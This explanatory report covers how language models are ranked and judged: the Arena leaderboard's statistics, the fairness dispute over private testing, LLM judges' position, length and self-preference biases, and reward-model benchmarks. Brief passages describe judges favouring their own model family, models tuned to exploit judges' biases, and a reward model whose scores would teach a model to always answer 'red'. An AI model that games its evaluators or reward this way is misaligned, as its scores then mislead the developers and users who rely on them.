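A visitor to the text section types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or calls a tie. Since May 2026 the ranking has also included votes from ordinary chats. In 10% of sessions in which someone is talking to a single model, Arena replaces the next answer with a battle between two randomly chosen models. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the battles also introduced two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects in the regression so that they do not count towards a model's score.

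Arena also discards duplicates, votes in which a model revealed its identity, and, since September 2025, all votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Any open voting site is vulnerable to people voting dishonestly to promote a model.

The image rankings work the same way, with voters comparing two pictures made from one prompt or two edits of the same picture. In February 2026 Arena began filtering out vague image prompts and publishing separate rankings by type of prompt. A separate "vision" ranking covers models that look at an image and answer in words. Some of its prompts were requests for new pictures, which those models could not make, so Arena filtered out those prompts as well.

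The video rankings once included votes from members of a Discord server, who could judge videos that others had requested. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. That person knows best what the video was supposed to show, but only one person now judges each pair of videos. Arena listed no speech rankings in November 2026.

A model's place varies greatly from one ranking to another. In the last week of November, a version of Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking for building web pages, 53 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. In the text ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon was first and another version of Fable 5.2 was eighth. The two scales have separate zero points, so a score of 1,822 for web pages can't be compared with a score of 1,527 for text.

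### Adjusting for style and for uneven sampling

Voters tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting, so a developer can raise a model's score by making it write more. In 2024 the research group LMSYS, which then ran the site, added style to the regression. In the method of LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the chance of winning depends on the difference in strength plus the effects of four style features: length, headings, bold text and lists. The regression estimates the strengths and style effects together:

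log-odds that A wins = θA − θB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and each γ is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. For length, z starts as A's length minus B's, divided by the sum of both. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore gives 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then put all the features on a common scale to make their effects comparable.

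Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When the group left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. After adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

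The adjustment can also penalise quality. A delay notice may be longer because it suggests another route, and the regression would give length some of the credit for that. LMSYS acknowledged the problem, noting that its data were observational and that good explanations are often long. Randomly varying length while keeping the content fixed would be a better test. The effects also differ by task: in August 2025 Arena went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores for its search ranking after finding that style worked differently there. (Length-controlled AlpacaEval applies a similar correction to an AI judge.)

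Arena shows new and leading models to voters more often than others, and this uneven sampling needs a different correction. Uneven sampling would make some scores more precise without biasing any of them if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right. But a model may do better against some opponents than its strength predicts, and an opponent it meets very often would then have too much influence on its score. Arena therefore gives less weight to each vote from a pair it shows often. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the public code behind the rankings, includes this step. Reweighting adds no information, so a model that voters rarely see still has a wide interval.

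### The dispute over fairness

The most serious criticism of Arena came in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Cohere, an AI company with models in the ranking, and at several universities and institutes. They analysed 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, and argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. They disclosed that some of them had submitted models to the site, and said that Cohere's experience there had prompted the study.

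They complained mainly that Arena let developers privately test unreleased models under false names, see the scores, and publish only the one they chose. Between January and March 2025 the researchers identified 27 such variants from Meta, 10 from Google, and none from an academic laboratory. A developer who tests ten equally good versions and publishes the highest score has partly selected for luck. If each score has an interval of ± 10 points, the highest of ten will on average be about 8 points too high.

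Singh and colleagues claimed a much larger gain. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but their text gives about 50 points from 20. Both figures come from simulations. They also entered the same model on the site itself twice, under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

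In its published reply, Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and said that this gain disappears as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the two copies' scores were within each other's margin of error.

Arena is right about the simulation, and a gap of 17 points between two scores with intervals of about ±20 is ordinary noise. But a developer who publishes the better of two scores exploits that noise. Eleven points also matters near the top, where it would have lifted the sixth-placed model of late November 2026 to third. New votes dilute the error, but about half of it remains if the published score combines 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones.

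The two sides disagree more fundamentally about variants that really differ. Arena says private testing helps developers find their best model, which is what a good benchmark should do. The gain from choosing among such variants would persist however many new votes were cast. But the chosen variant is the one Arena's voters like best, and it may not be the best for anyone else.

Singh and colleagues tried to measure this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and comparing each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The version trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the one with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% over the first. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and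 no human votes, so the 112% doesn't apply to its ranking. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that training on a site's prompts can improve results on similar prompts without improving general knowledge. Future prompts are often similar to past ones. For example, 7.3% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025.

This makes access to the data valuable. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Developers who serve their own models see every prompt sent to those models. Others had to rely on public releases or ask Arena for 20% of the data on their models. Arena complained that the study's 8.8% figure for open-source models left out open-weight ones such as Llama, and put the share for all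 open models at 40.9%. The difference is mostly due to how the models are categorized. The paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding the open-weight share brings the total to 38.6%.

Another complaint was that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. This is a reasonable aim for a website, but the policy also gives more free data to companies that are already ahead.

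Arena denied favouring any developer in private testing and said that each could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also denied having an "unstated policy", saying that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old rules had not made this clear.

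Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the official list of retired models had only 47. Retirement can distort a ranking because the prompts change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, so a multilingual model retired early would have a score based mostly on English prompts. In a simulation with four models and a task that gradually changed, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

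#### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the Arena score of an experimental chat version of its Maverick model, which was not the version people could download. Anyone who chose Maverick for that score got a model that voters liked much less. In LMArena's worked example for Arena-Rank, which uses votes released in July 2025, the experimental version was ninth, just below Grok 3 Preview and just above Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Arena's ranking of November 2026, those two models are 158th and 161st, and the Maverick that Meta released is 260th. Style may explain part of the difference, because the July example did not adjust for it.

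#### The policy of April 2026

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) directly address the Maverick problem. A ranked model must be available to the public through open weights, a documented API or a public service. A developer may launch a model on Arena first, but must release it within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one on Arena. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version. Developers must keep a model accessible for at least 30 days, and they can't stop the testing of a public model once it has begun or withhold the score.

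Arena still allows private testing, in which developers may enter several anonymous variants, withdraw any of them, and receive the scores and conversations privately. It marks the score of any model tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes have arrived. This rule applies to all developers, but Arena doesn't specify how many votes are enough. In 2025 it proposed a similar label only for developers testing more than ten models at once, to be removed after 2,000 new votes. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Arena still shows new and leading models more often, and it now lists every retired model.

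Singh and colleagues had asked for every private score to be published and for a fixed limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time. This policy includes neither, so a reader of the ranking still can't tell whether a developer tried two versions or thirty.

### How few votes can change first place

Even when the rules are fair, first place may depend on very little evidence. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would put a different model on top. Testing every combination is impractical, since 57,477 votes form about 1.65 billion pairs alone. Instead, they used the slope of the Bradley–Terry fit to estimate how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They started with the models closest in score, removed the votes that did most to keep one ahead of the other, and refitted the ranking. The refit confirms that each change they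 report occurs, but the method may miss an even smaller set of votes that would also change the top model.

In a historical set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes (0.003%) moved GPT-4-0125-preview out of first place and put GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version of the same model, there instead. The earlier version had lost those two votes to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Under the fitted scores, a top model should beat such opponents nearly every time, so each loss lowered its score more than a loss to an equal would have. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

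| Data | Who judged | Removals that changed first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | The public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Nobody (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | The public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | The public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | The public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | An AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
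| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-Bench's ranking was much more robust. Huang and colleagues credit its expert judges and its 80 carefully written questions. Those may well help, but MT-Bench also compares only six models, and the researchers found that rankings are harder to overturn when the scores are further apart. The NBA figure also suggests that careless voters are not the only cause of fragile rankings. No one votes on basketball results, yet 17 well-chosen games out of nearly 110,000 decided which team came first.

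Removing the most influential votes is a demanding test of Arena's ranking, since two votes lost at random would almost never be those two. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that random changes to up to 30 votes barely affected the overall order. It also set a stricter test, in which one model had to overtake another by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average, though several rankings still failed the test. Huang and colleagues showed that the top two models in the historical data were practically tied, which the ranking hid by simply listing one above the other.

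The percentages also depend on how many votes don't involve the models being compared. In the late November 2026 ranking, a rough calculation that ignores ties and reweighting suggests that removing about 90 of the leader's wins over equally strong opponents would erase its 7-point lead. Those wins are 0.001% of Arena's 9.2 million votes, but 2% of the 4,255 votes that involved the leader.

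## When can a language model stand in for the human judge?

A transit company can't ask passengers about every notice from every new version of its model. It can instead use an LLM judge, a large language model that developers prompt or train to score or compare outputs. (Some LLM judges also take in sound or images.) The judge is quick and cheap, but its verdicts are evidence of what passengers think only if they tend to match passengers' own judgments.

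### How a judge run works

Suppose the company wants to compare its tuned model with the baseline on 500 past delays. For each delay, a program sends the judge the original request, the two notices labelled A and B, and the criteria, such as whether a notice gives the right cause and length of the delay. It also sends instructions to write a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie, which the program extracts from the reply. The program then repeats the comparison with the notices swapped, because many judges favour one position.

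Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had the model judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. They counted a win only when the same answer won both times, and treated inconsistent verdicts as ties. If the tuned model's notice wins both times for 210 of 500 delays and loses both times for 150, the other 140 are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the tuned model's win rate is 56%.

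A judge can also score one answer at a time, which saves work when there are many models, since the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of models. But separate scores may not show small differences between two answers. When neither GPT-4 nor the experts called a tie, GPT-4's separate scores matched the experts' choices as often as its direct comparisons did, but the separate scores produced more ties.

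### Three benchmarks and their successors

Zheng's team built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to maths. Six models answered them, and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. On the first turn, when neither judge called a tie, GPT-4 and a human expert agreed on 85% of comparisons, while two human experts agreed on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

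GPT-4 wasn't necessarily a better judge than the experts, because a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by picking the popular answer. For example, if nine people in ten would choose the same answer in every pair, two random people would agree 82% of the time, but a judge that always picks the popular answer would agree with a random person 90% of the time.

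Agreement also varies widely around the average. GPT-4 agreed with people in about 70% of comparisons between closely matched models and in nearly all comparisons between very unequal ones. A tuned model and its baseline may well be closely matched, so the company should expect agreement closer to 70%.

The next two benchmarks rank models by comparing each with one fixed baseline, and both rankings were checked against Chatbot Arena's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) improved AlpacaEval, an existing test in which the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline's. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Arena-Hard in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They sorted 200,000 Arena prompts by topic, had a language model score them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and drew 500 from the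 high-scoring topics. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and rates them on a five-point scale, so a strong preference counts for more than a slight one.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Judge and baseline in the reported test | Reported match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | GPT-4, with no fixed baseline | 85% of verdicts without ties, 66% with ties |
| AlpacaEval | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo for both | Rank correlation with Arena of 0.94, or 0.98 after length control |
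| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts | GPT-4 Turbo, against an earlier GPT-4 | Rank correlation with Arena of 0.93, or 0.99 with style control on both sides |

A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, but a judge can order the models correctly and still make many mistakes on individual pairs. The correlation also depends on which models are ranked. Length-controlled AlpacaEval reached 0.98 across 38 models in Dubois's test, but 0.92 across the 20 leading models that Li's team used.

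A benchmark that correlates highly with Arena may still fail to separate similar models. In Li and colleagues' test, MT-Bench had a correlation of 0.90 with Arena, but its 95% confidence intervals were so wide that it distinguished only 22.6% of model pairs. Arena-Hard distinguished 87.4% and cost about $20 per model.

No single test has replaced these three. Arena-Hard now has a second version with 500 hard queries and 250 creative-writing prompts. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) used this version to study the choice of baseline with five newer judges. *JudgeArena* (2026) runs AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and both versions of Arena-Hard with an open-weight judge, Gemma 4, and adds prompts in Arabic, Chinese, Polish and Ukrainian. It also estimates a model's Arena score from 1,000 judged battles. Of its English tests, the second version of Arena-Hard was the hardest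 for every model tried. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines how changing the judge affects Arena-Hard's results.

### Predicting the verdict at equal length

The original AlpacaEval rewarded long answers. Dubois's team asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's, and estimated it with a regression fitted to the judge's recorded verdicts:

log-odds of a win = (θm − θb) + φ·tanh(d) + (ψm − ψb)·γx

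The θ terms are the models' strengths, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the middle term, d is the difference in length divided by the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the effect of length on the verdict. The tanh function flattens as the difference grows, so the first extra sentence affects the verdict more than the tenth. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γx, which may affect the two models differently.

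To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets d to zero, calculates the probability of a win on each of the 805 instructions, and averages the results. Suppose the strength and instruction terms add up to 0.2 for one delay notice, φ is 0.8, and the notice is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The regression predicts a 69% chance of winning, compared with 55% at equal length.

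The team also shrinks φ slightly towards zero, because otherwise a developer could truncate the answers on which a model did badly. The regression might then attribute their poor results to length instead of quality.

The length correction worked well for the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Telling it to be concise or detailed moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its corrected win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. For Claude 2.1, the correction only reduced the swing from about 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining swing may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful. But in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested length also moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

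### Why raw agreement flatters a judge

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an LLM judge and the passengers agree on 80% of pairs. If each chooses the tuned model's notice half the time, guessing at those rates would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. If each chooses the tuned notice 80% of the time, guessing would produce agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and kappa is 0.12/0.32, or 0.375. A program that always picked the tuned notice, without reading either one, would also match those passengers on 80% of pairs, but its kappa would be zero.

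In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) applied kappa to 21 judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They used MT-Bench's human preferences, RewardBench, and JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs with an objectively correct answer. Their three protocols measured agreement with the labels, consistency when the judge repeated a comparison, and bias towards position or length.

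On MT-Bench, the model judges agreed with people 79–85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman's team describes this as a drop of 33 to 41 points after correction for chance, but the correction probably explains only about half of the drop. The agreement figures leave out comparisons that people called ties, while the kappas appear to include them. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about a third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, which is almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. So a typical judge seems to lose about 20 points because it handles ties badly and another 17 or so because of the correction.

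Choosing a judge from one benchmark is also risky. In Norman and colleagues' detailed results, Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places, although their summary gives the largest change in rank as 14. Many changes in rank mean little, because all 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie within 0.135 of each other. Llama's drop is more serious because its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. A judge can therefore predict preferences about as well as its rivals and still be poor at recognising a correct answer.

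A model judge can also be consistent while repeating the same bias each time. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, close to the maximum of 1, but the share of wins it gave to the first position was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as consistent, and its share was 12.5 points away.

The study covers models released up to March 2026, so it doesn't include the Gemini 4 models that led Arena's ranking in November. The team also switched off or limited the judges' reasoning, and a judge that reasons at length might do better.

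Small judge models that run on a company's own computers can be consistent but wrong even when they mark one answer at a time, so that answer order cannot bias them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B mark 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama gave the same mark all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. But their marks correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters (0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen), and both marked too generously, Llama by 23 points on average. The answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, an obsolete model, so the correlations may not hold for competent writing. The human raters also agreed with each other far more than people usually do, perhaps because many answers were plainly bad.

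#### Changing the judge

A company may have to replace its judge in the middle of a project because providers retire old models. The win rate can then change even though the notices haven't. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Only two of their 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a gain in accuracy that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and both were between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. None of the newer MiniMax releases was reliably better than the one before it.

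A newer judge may make different mistakes even if its overall accuracy is the same. The company should therefore run both judges on the same stored notices before comparing this month's win rate with last month's.

### Position, length and family

Early judges had severe position bias. Zheng's team generated pairs of very similar answers with GPT-3.5 and showed them to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of pairs and Claude v1 for 24%. When their verdicts were inconsistent, the judges usually favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because some pairs would have looked the same to a person. In 2026, swapping the order of answers in MT-Bench's ordinary pairs changed 3.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and 19% of Qwen 3 8B's. On JudgeBench, it changed 38% of GPT-4o mini's.

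Judging each pair of answers in both orders stops position bias from favouring either model, but requires twice as many judgments. It also can't recover the verdict an unbiased judge would have given. If a third of verdicts change with the order, a third of the comparisons become ties that don't show which answer is better.

Length bias is harder to measure, because longer answers are often better. Zheng's team lengthened 23 answers without adding content by repeating each answer's list in different words. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

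Two audits from 2026 disagree about how much length bias remains. Norman's team found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of its 21 judges (below 0.011), and concluded that length was a much smaller problem than in 2023. But Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers and found that it still swayed the MiniMax judges in about 13% of cases, compared with 55% for the smallest Qwen3. Their test is more convincing because it changes the length without changing the substance, whereas a correlation across ordinary answers can hide effects that cancel out.

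The usual remedy is a regression like AlpacaEval's. Arena-Hard uses one that adjusts for formatting as well as length, as Arena's style control does. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5, but after the adjustment the detailed version scored slightly below the ordinary one. Such a regression corrects only for the features its designers include, so this one wouldn't correct for a judge's preference for confident or flattering language.

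A judge may also favour models from its own family, perhaps because their style is familiar. In Zheng's study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 points higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 gave itself one about 25 points higher. Both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so Zheng's team considered the result inconclusive. Li's team later found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked GPT models slightly higher than people did and Claude models lower. These judges are long out of date, so developers can't use the results to estimate the size of the effect in a current model.

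The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a model family that isn't in the comparison. This may not be enough if a developer trained its model on the same judge's preferences, since the model may have learned to produce answers that judge prefers. Developers have also exploited judges' biases to win comparisons on automatic benchmarks without improving their models' answers.

### Rubrics, panels and human labels

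A rubric gives the judge a written list of criteria instead of the vague question of which answer is better. For a delay notice, the judge might check whether it names Mill Road, says twenty minutes, and suggests another route. A person can then see why a notice lost and check whether the judge was right.

Language models can judge some yes-or-no questions well. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models with five prompt styles on eight yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether an answer encourages illegal activity. GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones closely matched the human labels. However, one person wrote all the labels, so the results don't show whether the models matched people in general or only that person's reading of the criteria.

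Language-model judges are less reliable on graded scales. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) tested four judges by changing answers in ways that should not have affected the verdict. The judges were less reliable when they scored essays from 1 to 6 than when they gave yes-or-no verdicts on safety. On most of the benchmarks, extra spaces and blank lines reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did. The essay scores were usually close even when they weren't exact, with average errors of a quarter to half a point. These are early results from only 10 to 16 original items per benchmark.

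A rubric also can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks. In a small test on ten maths questions, each shown with its answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when it solved the problem first, and to 3 when it was given its own earlier solution as a reference. Tiwari's judges had a detailed rubric with a description for each range of marks, and still gave poor answers high marks. If passengers care about something that the list leaves out, even perfect grading against the list will miss it.

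Checklists can change how often a judge picks a winner. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compares two ways of judging Arena battles. One asks GPT-4.1 for an overall verdict, and the other checks each answer against a list of facts it should contain. GPT-4.1's overall verdict was a tie in only 4.25% of single-turn battles. It matched 2,298 clear human choices and reversed 1,102, while the checklist method matched 1,862 and reversed 817. The checklist method made fewer reversals, but it also picked a winner less often in these battles. When both the method and the voter picked a winner, they agreed 68% of the time for GPT-4.1's overall verdict and 70% for the checklist.

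A judge can also call too many ties. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave judges two identical copies of an answer, so the only sensible verdict was a tie. Under strict instructions, Qwen2.5 32B passed all 102 tests. But when the answers differed, it chose the better one only 59% of the time under the same instructions, compared with 82% under neutral ones. The company would need to test a judge on both identical and different answers, because a judge that always called a tie would pass the test with identical copies.

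#### Panels of judges

Several judges can vote, in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Real panels are often closer to the second figure. Yang's team sampled several verdicts from the same model and found that their errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and about 0.7 for MiniMax. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

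A mixed panel of judges can still improve a ranking if its members have opposite biases, but it can't remove a bias they share. In Li's study, combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the preference for GPT models and raised the rank correlation with Arena to 0.965, compared with 0.932 and 0.952 for the two judges separately.

Judges can also debate each other, but the value of this is unclear. When Yang's team paired the smallest Qwen3 with stronger judges, accuracy rose by around 30 points after the first round. But the program had recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A and had not saved the original replies, so the team couldn't tell how much of the gain came from debate.

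#### Correcting the judge with a human sample

The company can also measure the judge's error on a small sample and subtract it. Suppose the judge compares 10,000 pairs of notices and prefers the tuned model's notice in 62% of them. Passengers then judge 300 of those pairs, chosen at random. On these 300, the tuned model's win rate is 61% with the judge and 54% with the passengers, so the judge overestimates it by 7 points. Subtracting 7 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 55% for all 10,000 pairs.

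Whether this is worth doing depends on how often the judge and the passengers agree. The passengers' 300 verdicts alone would give a standard error of about 2.9 points. If the judge agrees with passengers on 85% of pairs, the correction reduces the standard error to a little over 2 points. At 75% agreement, this simple correction brings no improvement, and the company might as well use the passengers' verdicts alone.

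The correction applies to the average and does not show which individual verdicts are wrong. It also applies only to these models, prompts and passengers. A new version of the model may behave differently, and the judge's error may no longer be 7 points.

### When the verdict supports a claim about people

Norman's team recommends five checks before relying on a judge: reporting kappa, swapping positions, repeating the runs, using at least two benchmarks, and looking for position bias even in a very consistent judge. These would rule out many bad judges. But a developer can complete all five using only public benchmarks, so a judge that passes may still disagree with bus passengers about delay notices.

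The company therefore needs at least two passengers to judge each pair in a random sample of its own pairs. The language model should agree with a passenger about as often as two passengers agree with each other, on the same pairs and with ties counted the same way. This comparison is fairer than requiring a fixed level of agreement, because some pairs have no clear winner.

For a claim about which model people prefer overall, the direction of the judge's errors matters more than their number. A judge can be wrong about a third of pairs and still identify the better model if its errors favour both models equally. But if every error favours the tuned model, an error rate of only 10% can turn that model's 45% win rate into 55%. Preference tuning makes one-sided errors more likely because it can teach a model the length and formatting that judges reward. When Dubois and colleagues corrected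 AlpacaEval for length, the models that fell furthest were open ones tuned with human feedback.

The claim should also cover only what the people in the sample judged. Verdicts from passengers who read the notices don't support a claim about passengers who hear them over a loudspeaker. If the company changes the judge, its instructions or the kind of notice, it needs a new sample.

With 85% agreement, the corrected win rate of 55% has a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 59%, which supports the claim that passengers prefer the tuned model's notices. The 300 passenger verdicts alone would give an interval of 48% to 60%, which includes 50% and so doesn't establish a preference. The judge's uncorrected 62% has a much narrower interval, but it doesn't account for the judge's 7-point bias.

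## How are reward models tested, and does a good test score predict a better tuned model?

An LLM judge usually compares models after training. A reward model scores outputs during training, far more than people could check, and the language model learns from those scores even when they are wrong. Training a language model just to test a reward model is expensive, so developers first test the reward model on comparisons with known answers.

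Each test item has a prompt, an output labelled as better, and one or more labelled as worse. The reward model scores each output separately, and the item counts as correct if the better output scores highest. For example, if a delay notice naming the right street scores 2.3 and one naming the wrong street scores 1.1, the item is correct. It would still be correct if the first notice scored 1.2, because the size of the gap doesn't matter. Ranking accuracy is the share of correct items.

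Accuracy suits reward models because developers usually train them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the differences between scores matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) give a more practical reason in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*: accuracy needs only labels that say which output is better, whereas checking the scores themselves would require the true reward, which nobody can measure. Accuracy also works for generative reward models, which write out their reasons and then pick a winner. But accuracy treats all wrong rankings as equally bad and ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

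The first widely used test, RewardBench (2024), consists of pairs of answers on chat, reasoning and safety. Some of it leaked into training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of Skywork-Reward, which once ranked first on RewardBench, removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the test's prompts.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In every domain except Ties, the reward model has to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25%.

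| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors, some of them planted |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Miss the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a harmful request, at least in part | Comply |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
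| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Incorrect answers |

About 70% of the prompts in the test by Malik's team come from real, previously unpublished conversations. Many other tests reuse prompts from the benchmarks that developers later use to measure the tuned model, so a high correlation between test and benchmark scores may partly reflect the shared prompts. Malik's team checked its prompts against twenty such benchmarks to rule out overlap.

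The labels vary in quality. Programs verified the constraints in the instruction-following domain, and people checked every maths item. For factuality, GPT-4o labelled the answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked them. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed, but a mistake both made would have stayed in unless the team caught it in a spot check.

One prompt in the Ties domain is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and many wrong ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 5, indigo 4 and the other rainbow colours scores in between, while the highest-scoring wrong answer, brown, gets 2. The reward model does well on both parts of the Ties score, because every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap of 2 between indigo and brown is larger than the spread of 1 among the right answers. If red had got 9, the order would still be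 correct, but the spread of 5 would exceed the gap of 2. A language model trained on those scores would gain more by switching from indigo to red than from brown to indigo, so it would learn to say red every time.

The final score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so each Ties prompt has nearly five times the weight of a Focus prompt. When the test came out, leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, since a reward model that is right on 90% of pairs would pick the best of four responses only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters had the highest score in the paper, 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 79.5.

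Researchers still use the test, but not always in the same form. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes all 1,865 items, while *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits Ties, leaving 1,763. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also omits Ties and splits each remaining item into three pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 90.1 in that version, so a reader comparing the two papers might think it had improved by more than ten points.

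### Choosing an answer and training on the score

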